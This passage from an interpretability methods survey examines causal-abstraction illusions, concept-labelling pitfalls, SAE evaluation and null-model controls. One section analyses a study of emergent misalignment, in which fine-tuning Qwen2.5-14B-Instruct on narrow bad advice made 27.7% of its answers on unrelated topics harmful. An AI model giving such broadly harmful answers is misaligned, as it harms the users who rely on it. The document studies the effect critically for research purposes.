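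The experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activation and then stretches two of the new coordinates, which adds three adjustable numbers. In the agreement task, the researchers trained the map to make female subjects take plural verbs, which no competent model of English does. In Pythia-1B, the map had strong effects and worked better than a rotation. In Qwen2-1.5B, its log-odds score at the best layer was 2.83, so the swap multiplied the odds of the wrong verb form by about 17. The best rotation multiplied them by about 8. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did as well as the more flexible map, and both multiplied the odds by about 12. The paper leaves open whether those rotations had also found parasites.

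The addition task matters more because a researcher might really propose a carry variable. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but rotations had failed to find a carry variable in it in an earlier benchmark. The slightly more flexible map appeared to find one in layer 20. With the same setup, the researchers then trained the map to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for each number. It is implausible that the model adds 7 when it carries, so success with 10 is weak evidence that it uses the variable the map found.

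Two further checks supported the same conclusion. Removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The drop is slightly larger than for random pairs, but very small for a variable that nearly half of all sums should need. The researchers also moved activations to different points in the two-dimensional plane and recorded the outputs. In both parasitic cases, the groups of inputs differed along one diagonal of the plane and the outputs changed along the other. In the same test on real subject-verb agreement in number, each group of inputs already lay in the region that produced its own verb form.

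Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge several limits to these results. The removal test isn't conclusive, because the model may represent the carry in a non-linear way that their map misses, and it may compensate for removed dimensions. They have no general definition of when two directions are causally unrelated, and they don't know how common parasites are in published work. The agreement example is also harmless in itself, because no researcher would propose that algorithm.

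### Many explanations for one small network

A restrictive map doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Two common research strategies gave very different numbers of explanations.

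One strategy is to find a circuit, a part of the network that still computes XOR when the researcher removes everything else, and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They could interpret each circuit in 536 ways on average by assigning a logic gate such as AND or OR to each neuron, which gave more than 45,000 explanations. The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that could hold its variables, as DAS does. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms, and both fitted the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 ways altogether.

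Most of these explanations contradict one another, because they assign different algorithms to the network or put the same variable in different places. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

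It is unclear how far this applies to language models. A two-input truth table has only four rows, so an explanation has few chances to fail, while a language model receives far more varied inputs. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but that part of the network was again tiny. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because in their experiments this still left more than one candidate.

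### The defence of causal abstraction

In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described an earlier illusion of the same kind, in which one of the two directions has no effect on the output. According to *Parasite Features*, Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, replied that a faithful representation can partly overlap with directions that later layers ignore. An intervention on such directions is therefore not necessarily misleading. Méloux and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues also argued in this reply that explanations found by DAS remain useful because they let researchers predict and control the model.

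This is a good defence of DAS as a way to control a model, because the gender map does change the verb. The defence doesn't support the claim that the model uses gender to choose its verbs, since the two aren't connected when the model runs normally. Sutter, Yao and colleagues add that a test accepting any pair of directions that meets a few geometric conditions can't distinguish a mechanism already in the model from one created by the map.

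A defender can also argue that causal abstraction requires more than high interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues point out that the full theory requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving out any component. Stricter tests based on the theory might reject many of their 45,000 explanations. The theorem about non-linear maps covers the weaker version, which considers only swaps between activations that real inputs can produce, but researchers normally use that version.

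### Restrictions that make a fitted match informative

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends different remedies for two causes of ambiguity. If many explanations fit because the data rule out too few of them, researchers should allow fewer kinds of explanation. If the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour, researchers need more targeted interventions. A fitted map may need both remedies.

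The most basic restriction is to fix the type of map and the number of dimensions before seeing the results, starting with a rotation and very few dimensions. If the rotation fails and the researcher tries a more flexible map, the new result needs its own controls, because in the addition task three extra adjustable numbers were enough to turn a failure into an apparent discovery.

The same map should then be tested on false hypotheses. The hypothesis that a carry adds 7 is a good decoy because it changes only the claim and keeps the inputs, layer and map the same. If the decoy scores about as well as the real hypothesis, the score is no evidence of which one is true. This is a version of Horn and Knapp's random targets, and it requires only more training runs. Fitting the map to a network with random weights also helps, but it may miss parasites, because the directions that a parasite connects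 can come from training.

New test data should contain new names and words as well as new combinations of old ones. Testing on such data exposed the non-linear maps, but it isn't enough to expose linear ones. In another experiment from *Parasite Features*, a linear map made the topic of a review, food or entertainment, control whether Llama 3.1 8B judged it positive or negative. The test reviews used nouns and adjectives that never appeared in training, yet the swap still multiplied the odds of the intended judgment by 37 on average. Topic and sentiment both have directions that generalise to new words, so a false connection between them does too.

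A match that passes these tests with a simple map is good evidence that the network represents the variable in roughly the proposed form. A failure is harder to interpret, because some networks represent information non-linearly, which a rotation can miss. The researcher then has to allow a more flexible map, which makes the same score weaker evidence.

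## How the choice of concepts and data changes the match

Changing the concepts or the data can change a feature's label, even if a researcher uses no fitted maps and computes every score correctly. In an invented example, a feature fires on 100 texts in a collection, including 75 of the 150 legal texts. The F1 of 0.60 for "legal" is the highest on the concept list, so the researcher labels the feature "legal". Contracts make up 90 of the legal texts, and the feature fires on 72 of them. Adding "contract" to the list would change the label to "contract", which has an F1 of 0.76. Removing the contracts from the collection would instead lower the F1 for "legal" to 0.07, because the feature fires on only 3 of the other 60 legal texts.

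| Concept and collection | Texts with the concept | Firings | Shared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Legal", all texts | 150 | 100 | 75 | 0.60 |
| "Contract", all texts | 90 | 100 | 72 | 0.76 |
| "Legal", contracts removed | 60 | 28 | 3 | 0.07 |

The network and the feature are the same in every row. The original label had some basis, since three quarters of the firings are on legal texts, but 72 of those 75 shared texts are contracts. The feature fires on only 5% of other legal texts. Removing a narrower concept and scoring the broader one again is therefore a simple check on any general label. Enrichment would not reveal the failure, because in a collection of 10,000 texts it would still be about 18 after contracts are removed.

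The concept list and the choice of texts each affected the result here. A feature's label can also depend on the negative examples used to define a concept's direction, and on whether the matching rule allows one feature per concept or several.

### The concept list

Setting a minimum score allows the answer "no match". With a minimum F1 of 0.5, the feature in the last row would get no label. Network Dissection (NetDissect), which labels neurons in image models by how well their activations overlap with labelled parts of images, sets a low minimum. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, list a neuron labelled "tent" with an intersection over union of 0.042, just above the cut-off of 0.04. That cut-off corresponds to an F1 of about 0.08, hardly better than the failed "legal" match. Overlap is harder to achieve in images than between whole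 texts, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but a label with so little overlap describes little of what the neuron does.

A list can also contain concepts the network is unlikely to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues examined explanations of a scene-recognition model, one of which explained "bathroom" using the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. When they trained simple classifiers on the features of a standard image network, all five concepts were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. It would be odd for a network to recognise a bathroom by first recognising something harder, such as a screen door. They recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn, which they call necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

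Adding concepts makes explanations harder to read. In a study with 125 participants, people recognised 72% of the concepts in an image when the explanation used 8 concepts, but only 57% when it used 32. Most participants wanted no more than 32. Researchers can avoid this problem by searching a long list of concepts and showing readers only the best matches, provided they also report the length of the list.

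### The texts and images

The best-known demonstration that data can change a neuron's apparent meaning is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran BERT, a 2018 language model, on 624,712 sentences from four sources and read the ten sentences in each source that activated a neuron most strongly. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer website, were questions about what songs mean. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. On average, they counted 2.5 different patterns for each neuron they examined.

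They explain this by the shape of BERT's activation space. Sentences from the four sources lie in largely separate regions, and nearby sentences tend to have similar meanings. Within one source, the sentences farthest along a given direction often come from a single cluster and share a theme. In another source, the same direction leads to a different cluster. Random directions showed patterns about as often as neurons did (82% against 80%), as this explanation predicts.

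Some meanings did hold across sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five levels of activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one level to the next. Within a single source, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs. About 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four sources. If the order of the levels were random, 1.7% would show a trend in any one source, and almost none would show the same trend in all four. Some associations were therefore real and general, but a researcher reading the top ten sentences from one source couldn't identify them.

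Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar dependence in images. They labelled 123 neurons of the scene model twice, once with each of two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Sixty neurons got very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A neuron could respond to both concepts, but the score for the other collection's concept was usually below NetDissect's cut-off.

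They advise choosing images that resemble the model's training data. This is sensible for finding out what a neuron does in normal use, but it wouldn't have revealed that the "lung opacity" neuron responds to hospital markings. A researcher who suspects a shortcut needs data in which the concept and the shortcut occur separately.

Newer results for SAEs are somewhat more reassuring. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) took labels based on chatbot conversations and scored them, unchanged, on text from other domains. For an SAE on a model with 70 billion parameters, the F1 scores were distributed similarly across three very different datasets. The paper presents these results as preliminary. A stable distribution also doesn't show that each feature kept its score, since some labels could have improved while others got worse.

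### The negative examples

When the reference is a direction, it also depends on what the researcher contrasts the concept with. TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a linear classifier to separate activations on examples of a concept from activations on a comparison set, often of random images. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. One random set might give a misleading vector by chance, so the method repeats the training with many random sets and tests whether the results are consistent.

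Drawing more random sets doesn't remove a bias that all the sets share. Suppose that activations have one direction for legality and a perpendicular one for formality. Contracts lie at 1 on legality and 2 on formality, and casual texts lie at 0 on both. If nearly all random texts are casual, the difference between the average contract and the average random text is about (1, 2), which has a cosine of about 0.89 with the formality direction but only 0.45 with the legality direction. A researcher who used this difference as the "legal" direction and searched for features by cosine would match it to a formality feature.

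Using academic papers as the negative examples, at 0 on legality and 2 on formality, gives a difference of (1, 0), which is the legality direction. With an equal mix of casual texts and papers, the difference between averages is (1, 1), which is no closer to legality than to formality. A classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from both groups would recover the legality direction even from the mixture, because formality no longer separates contracts from everything else. Good negative examples therefore lack the concept but have the properties that usually accompany it.

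Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how much concept activation vectors vary between datasets. For 32 concepts, they trained one vector on ADE20k and one on Pascal. Each set of vectors recognised its concepts reasonably well in its own dataset, but the average cosine between the two vectors for a concept was only 0.078. The two vectors for a concept were trained on different positive and negative examples. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

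The low cosine similarity may exaggerate how differently the two vectors rank images. If the vectors differ mainly along directions in which activations hardly vary, they will still rank most images in the same order. Testing each vector on the other dataset's images would show whether the rankings differ in practice.

### One feature or several

The matching rule can change the label back from "contract" to "legal", even when the features fire on exactly the same texts as before. Suppose that a second feature fires on 50 court judgments and nothing else, and that the first feature fires on none of them. Together the two features fire on 150 texts, of which 125 are legal, so as a pair they match "legal" with an F1 of 0.83. Under a many-to-one rule, the network therefore has a good representation of "legal" in two parts, whereas under a one-to-one rule it has a contract feature and a rather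 poor match for "legal".

When a concept is matched to a group of features, any baseline has to combine features in the same way. The match also becomes harder to interpret as the group grows. Few people would say that a network represents "legal" as a unit if it took 15 features to cover the concept.

*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) avoids pairing altogether. It sorts a model's activations into clusters, then compares two sets of clusters by checking whether tokens grouped together in one are also grouped together in the other. But the result still depends on which measure the researcher chooses. In Qwen3-8B, a widely used linear measure showed little beyond two large blocks of similar layers, while the paper's measure showed finer structure inside those blocks.

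### Testing SAEs against human annotations

Klotz and colleagues compared single features with coalitions on two human-labelled image datasets, CUB and COCO. CUB contains bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as bill shape, and COCO contains everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. They trained four kinds of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 features, on the activations of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2.

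Their one-to-one rule picks the feature with the highest F1 for each concept. Their many-to-one rule builds a coalition:

1. Choose the feature that best agrees with the concept's labels, using a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision.
2. Set aside the positive examples on which that feature fires.
3. Choose the feature that best fits the remaining positives, and count the coalition as firing whenever any member fires.
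4. Stop when another feature no longer raises the F1 of the whole coalition, or when the coalition has three members.

Coalitions of features consistently matched concepts better than single features, but it was essential to set aside the examples already covered when choosing features. For one kind of SAE with 2,048 features, a coalition of up to ten features chosen this way scored 0.40 above an untrained SAE on COCO. The ten features with the best individual scores were only 0.16 above it, because many of them were redundant or fired too widely. When coalitions could include up to 20 features, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer. On the birds, all the SAEs scored well below linear probes trained on the same CLIP activations, so those activations contain information about the attributes that the features don't isolate.

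A feature can still score well on a concept by responding to something that often appears with it. In one SAE, the feature that best matched "sports ball" fired most strongly on four tennis scenes, one of which showed no ball. To separate a concept from what usually appears with it, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one concept. The edit changed one attribute in 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, such as a breast from plain to spotted, and removed one kind of object in 2,534 pairs of scenes.

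They then checked whether the matched features changed in the right direction. If the plain breast becomes spotted, the features matched to "spotted breast" should switch on and those matched to "plain breast" should switch off. The test score is the sum of the two net rates of correct switching. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

A better match didn't always mean a better response to the edits. In one kind of SAE trained on CLIP's activations on the birds, the match improved as the SAE grew to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Across all the SAEs, the match and response scores correlated positively on the birds. On the scenes, the correlation was near zero for coalitions and negative for single features.

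Klotz and colleagues interpret this as broad agreement with exceptions, and recommend SAEs of moderate size. The recommendation fits most of their CLIP results, although the drop at large sizes was milder with DINOv2. "Broad agreement" seems to overstate the result for the scenes, where choosing the SAE with the best match score would not have helped find the one that responded best to edits.

The edits also affected coalitions matched to attributes that should not have changed. These coalitions switched on or off in 12% of cases on the scenes and 21% on the birds. The paper calls these rates low, but 21% is high for a test designed to isolate a single change. Faulty edits may explain part of the problem. In a blind check of bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter, reviewers rejected about 11%.

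The labels caused some of the poor matches. A coalition matched to "striped breast" responded to a clearly striped bird that the annotators had marked as not striped. Another, matched to "orange upperparts", responded to birds with orange underparts instead. For the rare attribute "purple underparts", none of the top four pictures was correct. The method also can't name a feature, however clear, if nobody annotated what it stands for.

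### The describer's expectations

A model that writes feature descriptions can propose any phrase, so its prior over plausible concepts takes the place of a fixed concept list. Suppose a feature fires on the names of cities in hotel reviews, and the strongest examples happen to mention Paris, Rome and Madrid. The model may well write "capital cities", a familiar category that fits every example it was given, although the feature also fires on Barcelona.

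People have the same tendency. Bolukbasi and colleagues mixed sets of ten random sentences with the sets of top sentences, without telling the annotators which were which. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the random sets, and one of them did in another 38%. Annotators also differed greatly in how many patterns they found, from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether feature descriptions hold outside the main language of a model's training text. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which of 16,384 SAE features fired on the last token.

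Many features followed meaning. The features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase made up 39% of those that fired on either, averaged over layers, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. Karne then selected features that fired on both versions of a sentence and whose descriptions matched its content, and checked whether they also fired on the Serbian translation. These features missed the translation up to four times as often as they missed an English paraphrase. They also missed Serbian in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as the same words in Latin letters. Their descriptions did not indicate these differences.

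Karne points out that the factor of four is an upper limit, because the features were selected for firing on English and Russian. The comparison between alphabets doesn't have this problem. It is less clear that the descriptions are to blame. Features described by surface form, such as a language or a type of punctuation, would not be expected to carry over to Serbian, yet including them barely changed the miss rates. The experiment therefore shows that features cover languages unevenly, and that a description like "deception" leads readers to expect wider coverage than the feature has.

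The pattern was the same for descriptions by Claude Sonnet and by Gemini Flash Lite. Both models may tend to use the same familiar categories, though, so their agreement can't rule out a shared bias. A more direct test would be to give the same model the same snippets with the firing marks moved to random words, then score the original and new descriptions on where the feature really fires. If the new description did as well, the real marks would have added nothing to what the model could infer from the text alone.

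### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

Perhaps researchers shouldn't start from a list of concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts the researcher couldn't have named beforehand, and less useful for detecting concepts already chosen. They cite an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using SAE features did no better than classifiers using the activations directly. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, because an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a concept than the activation it came from.

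Discovery is a different task because the search produces the concept. In one example, researchers looked for what makes people click on news headlines. They used an SAE to supply thousands of candidate features, a statistical procedure to select the ones that predict clicks, and a language model to describe them. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from other methods, and human raters found them more helpful. In another example, a language model writing a rhyming couplet had a "rabbit" feature active before it began the line that ends in "rabbit". Researchers confirmed by intervention that the model was planning the rhyme.

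Peng and colleagues add that discoveries can be checked. If a feature is described as "headlines about protest", a researcher can label new headlines for protest and see whether they get more clicks. An unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in detection, because this check would catch a false discovery. They also concede that results for known concepts are improving.

The argument is convincing for research about headlines. If protest headlines do get more clicks, the finding is true even if the description fits the feature badly. But a claim about the language model depends on the description matching the feature. Checking new headlines doesn't test that match, which is why the couplet example needed an intervention.

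Discovering concepts also depends on the texts and describer the researcher chooses, and on the SAE, which limits what can be found. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each SAE design can only isolate concepts with certain shapes. In a standard SAE, a feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can't pick out a group of activations surrounded by others. On artificial data, two common designs had low F1 scores for a group that no flat boundary could separate, while a new design that measures distances scored well on it. A missing SAE feature is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

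Since some reference is unavoidable, it is practical to fix it before the test. A researcher who finds the "contract" feature can write down the concept, the score, the matching rule and a minimum F1, then collect new texts. These should include contracts, other legal documents, and non-legal texts that are worded like contracts, such as the rules of a board game. If "contract" falls below the minimum, the result is "no match", and the researcher can't keep the label by choosing another score or dropping the board game rules. Somebody may later propose a concept that fits better, such as "lists of obligations", and test it against "contract" on new texts under the same rules.

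## Null models and what each one rules out

A researcher who has chosen the concept, scoring method and texts in advance still needs to know what score to expect if the claimed relation between feature and concept doesn't exist. A null model provides that score by removing the relation. If the researcher removes anything else along with it, that could also explain a difference between the real score and the expected one.

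### The permutation test

The simplest null model shuffles the concept labels among the passages, as in the test based on the maximum statistic. If $b$ of $m$ shuffled searches produce a best score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+m}$$

If 12 of 999 shuffles reach the observed maximum, p is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

Both ones in the formula count the real labelling. If the labels have nothing to do with the activations, the real order is one more random order. The observed maximum is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 13/1,000 chance of being in the top 13. Without the ones, p would be 0 whenever no shuffle reached the observed score, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. The p-value is still an estimate, with a standard error of about 0.004 in this example.

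This reasoning requires exchangeability: if the claim were false, every order of the labels would have been equally likely. The labels must also be shuffled before any step that uses them. If a researcher uses the real labels to pick 50 promising features and shuffles only for the final comparison, the selection raises the real score but not the shuffled scores.

### Why a weak null makes any structure look significant

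A small p-value means the real data differ from the null model in some way that affects the score. The null model usually lacks other properties of the real data besides the claimed relation, and any of these could explain the difference.

Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 passages are formal and 100 are legal, and that 90 of the legal passages are formal. A feature fires on every formal passage and nothing else, so it fires on 90 legal passages. If a researcher shuffles the legal labels across all 10,000 passages, the feature will fire on an average of 20 passages labeled legal, with a standard deviation of 4. None of 999 such shuffles would come near 90, so p = 0.001. Now suppose the researcher shuffles the legal labels among the formal passages and, separately, among the informal ones. Every shuffle leaves 90 legal labels on formal passages, which equals the observed overlap, so p = 1. The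 full shuffle shows that the feature and the label are related, and the restricted one shows that formality accounts for the whole relation.

More data make a weak null model easier to reject. The observed overlap is 17.6 standard deviations above the shuffled average with 10,000 passages, but would be 5.6 above it with 1,000 passages in the same proportions. Activations reflect word frequency, position, topic and language, so in a large dataset almost any feature will differ from a null model that includes none of these.

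Stricter null models keep more of this structure. The table lists eight and the claim about a feature that each one tests. It omits the claim that a feature is associated with the concept in one dataset, because testing that requires new passages, not a null model.

| Null model | Keeps | Destroys | Claim it tests | Cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Activations, number of labelled passages | Every link between labels and text | Above chance | Dependence between passages; a match through vocabulary or topic |
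| Shifted or block-shuffled labels | The same, plus similarity between neighbours | Links between labels and particular passages | Above chance | A match through vocabulary or topic; earlier selection of features |
| Random directions | Number of directions and dimensions | Any relation to the activations | Above chance, or used by the model if the test intervenes | That any direction with high variance would do as well |
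| Random directions with the covariance of the activations | The same, plus typical variance | Any specific meaning | Above chance, or used by the model if the test intervenes | Effects of clusters and of rare, strong features |
| Features matched on firing rate | Real features, how often and how strongly they fire | Selection for the concept | Above chance, or used by the model if the test intervenes | Effects of any property left unmatched |
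| Decoy concepts | Network, features, frequency and clustering of the concept | The concept's meaning | Above chance | That an untrained network would match as well |
| Randomised model | Architecture, inputs, matching procedure | Everything the network learned | Learned in training | That the network learned something else that correlates with the concept |
| SAE with frozen random parts | Trained network, training of the other SAE parts | What the frozen parts would have learned | None directly; tests whether the SAE's own learning matters | That a randomised model would match as well |

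### Shuffled pairs and the convergence of models

Shuffling also works when the reference is another network. For example, a researcher can run photographs through an image model and their captions through a language model, then score how similar the two sets of activations are. Re-pairing the photographs and captions at random shows what score unrelated activations would get.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) used this method to re-examine the hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow, even if one learns from images and another from text. The evidence included similarity scores that rose with model size. Gröger and colleagues identified two properties of large models that raise such scores even without convergence.

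One is width, the number of dimensions $d$ in an activation. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common score, compares the similarities among $n$ inputs in one model with those in the other, and ranges from 0 to 1. It is based on the covariances between the dimensions of the two models. If the models are unrelated and their dimensions are independent with variance 1, the expected sum of the squared covariances is

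$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

because each of the $d_x d_y$ pairs of dimensions contributes a small chance value. After CKA's normalisation, the chance level grows roughly with $d/n$. For two models of equal width, a short calculation gives about $d/(n+d)$. The experiments on real models covered ratios of $d/n$ from 0.19 to 8, over which pure noise of this kind would score between 0.16 and 0.89. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, so the effective dimension should replace $d$ and the chance level is lower.

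Scores based on nearest neighbours avoid most of this problem. For each input, the researcher lists the $k$ closest inputs in each model and measures how much the two lists overlap. With $n$ inputs, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

The other property is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best pair. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum among $M$ unrelated pairs is at most

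$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ measures its spread and $C$ is a constant. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller than with independent pairs. In simulations with pure noise, the best CKA score was still higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

Their calibrated score corrects for both. With 200 random re-pairings and a 5% error rate, the researcher sorts the 201 scores, including the real one, and takes the 191st as the threshold $\tau$. The calibrated score is

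$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right)$$

where $s$ is the observed score and $s_{\max}$ the highest possible one, usually 1. A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50, but 0.56 if the threshold is 0.10. To calibrate the best pair of layers, the researcher applies the same re-pairing to all layers and records the maximum each time. Calibrating every pair separately and then choosing the best still inflated the result.

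Gröger and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 1,024 images and captions and 204 pairings of language and vision models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' performance ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which compares activations after rotating one set onto the other, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest-neighbour agreement, it stayed near 0.85. Experiments with video models showed the same contrast, although neighbour agreement rose with the language model's ability only for the two larger video models.

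After calibration, more capable models still increasingly agree on which inputs are close to one another, which Gröger and colleagues call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one, since models that shared all their distances would also share their neighbours. A version of CKA that registers only short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models don't agree on how close the inputs are. Gröger and colleagues rightly present the result for overall geometry as a lack of evidence for convergence, since a correlation of 0.45 doesn't show that convergence is absent.

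Random re-pairing is a weak null for the surviving claim too. It destroys every connection between a photograph and its caption, so agreement on neighbours could come from a distinction as coarse as animals versus buildings. The inputs alone can't explain why better models agree more, because every model received the same ones. Re-pairing captions only among photographs of animals would test for finer agreement. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped samples need this kind of restricted shuffle.

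### Shifted series and shuffled blocks

In data that form a sequence, neighbouring values tend to be similar, which statisticians call autocorrelation. A full shuffle removes this similarity, just as it removes the smoothness of a brain map, and so sets the chance level too low. For example, if two unrelated series of 1,000 values each have a correlation of 0.9 between successive values, the correlation between the two series will be above 0.1 or below −0.1 about 31% of the time. A full shuffle would put that probability at about 0.2%.

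A circular shift slides one series along the other and moves values pushed off the end back to the start, which preserves the autocorrelation. For text, the equivalent is to shuffle whole documents, but this leaves fewer possible arrangements. With four legal documents and four others, there are only 70 ways to assign the labels, so no number of random shuffles can justify a p-value below 1/70.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, used circular shifts to test whether three models that process video, sound and text share features that also track brain activity. They trained an SAE on each of Qwen3-Omni, Ming-flash-omni-2.0 and MiniCPM-o 4.5. From each SAE, they selected 184 to 190 features that followed the brain responses of four people watching the sitcom *Friends*. For each pair of models, they then matched the selected features one to one to maximize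 the total correlation over 13,383 time points.

The paired features correlated at 0.51 to 0.53 on average. Zhang and colleagues then shifted all of one model's series together by each of 12,044 possible amounts and repeated the pairing after each shift. The highest average correlation from the shifted data was 0.04, so p is 1/12,045. Autocorrelation and the freedom to choose the best pairing therefore don't explain the agreement.

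The test doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from selection. Zhang and colleagues chose both sets of features because they followed the same brain signals, and the test doesn't repeat that selection after shifting the data. If two features each correlate at 0.3 with a brain signal and are otherwise unrelated, they correlate with each other at 0.09, which is higher than the maximum from the shifted data. This effect alone probably can't produce 0.53, because each feature would need a correlation of about 0.73 with the signal, and the study's full prediction models reached only 0.34 to 0.38 on average across brain regions.

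More likely, the features in both models respond to obvious events in the show, such as someone speaking, which also affect the brain. The match between the models would then be real, but untrained networks might produce it too. Running the same selection and pairing on randomised models would test whether they do, and repeating the selection with shifted brain signals would measure the effect of selection.

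Zhang and colleagues also paired random sets of features not selected for brain alignment, and these correlated at only 0.04. This low score doesn't show that brain-aligned features are shared more than others, because even if every Qwen3-Omni feature had an exact counterpart among Ming's 16,384, random sets of 185 and 184 features would contain only about two matching pairs.

### Random directions and the matched-rank control

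Researchers who claim that a direction or subspace is special usually compare it with random directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how easily real structure outperforms random directions. In emergent misalignment, further training on narrow bad advice makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical responses after telling it that the writer was either reckless or careful. In each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), the differences in activation gave a four-dimensional persona subspace.

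The persona subspaces from different domains overlapped by an average of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random four-dimensional subspaces of the model's 5,120 dimensions overlap by 4/5,120, or 0.00078, so the persona overlap was 657 times the random level. But subspaces for writing style overlapped by 0.801, about 1,025 times the random level, and those for topic by 0.455, about 580 times. Since all three far exceed the random level, this comparison can't show what is particular to persona. Nadaf therefore measured the overlap between the shared persona subspace and the shared style subspace and found it was 0.182, which means that persona is mostly distinct from style but not independent of it.

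The same problem appeared when Nadaf measured the cosine between the first step of training on insecure code and the direction of broad misalignment. The cosine was 0.019, thousands of times the value for a random direction, but the first step of training on harmless chat gave a higher value, 0.024.

In the main experiment, Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations at three layers throughout the harmful training. None of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% after ordinary training. As a control, Nadaf removed a random subspace of the same rank (number of dimensions) at the same layers, and 27.5% of the answers were misaligned.

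A control rules out only explanations that apply equally to it and the real condition. Here the rank, layers and operation are the same, so the result can't come from removing just any four dimensions. But Nadaf states that the control doesn't match how much of the activations' squared length each subspace carries. A random subspace carries about 0.08%, and the persona subspace carries much more. Removing any subspace with a large share might therefore have had the same effect. Nadaf also drew only one random subspace and repeated the training three times with it, so the control shows how much results vary between training runs but not between random subspaces.

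The control subspace's unmatched share of the activations matters because the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Its rate of giving the intended bad financial advice fell from 90% to zero, as it would if the removal had prevented the model from learning from the harmful data. Nadaf argues that the removal didn't just slow learning, because a slower learner would have become misaligned late, and misalignment stayed at zero at all four checkpoints. This makes slow learning unlikely, but the model may still have learned almost nothing from the data. A control subspace that carried the same share of the activations as the removed one would help to test this.

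### Random directions with the covariance of the activations

Random directions are a closer match to the directions a network uses if they are drawn with the same covariance as the activations. To draw one, the researcher subtracts the average activation from each activation, multiplies each result by its own random normal number and adds up the products. The sum tends to point where the activations vary most. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a uniformly random direction accounts for 0.04% of the variance on average, while one drawn this way accounts for about 2% if the effective dimension is 49.

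If the concept direction is the difference between the average activations of two groups of passages, shuffling the labels also produces control directions for an intervention. Each shuffle gives the difference between the averages of two random groups, and these differences vary most along the directions in which the activations vary most. A researcher who has already run the shuffles can reuse these directions instead of drawing new ones.

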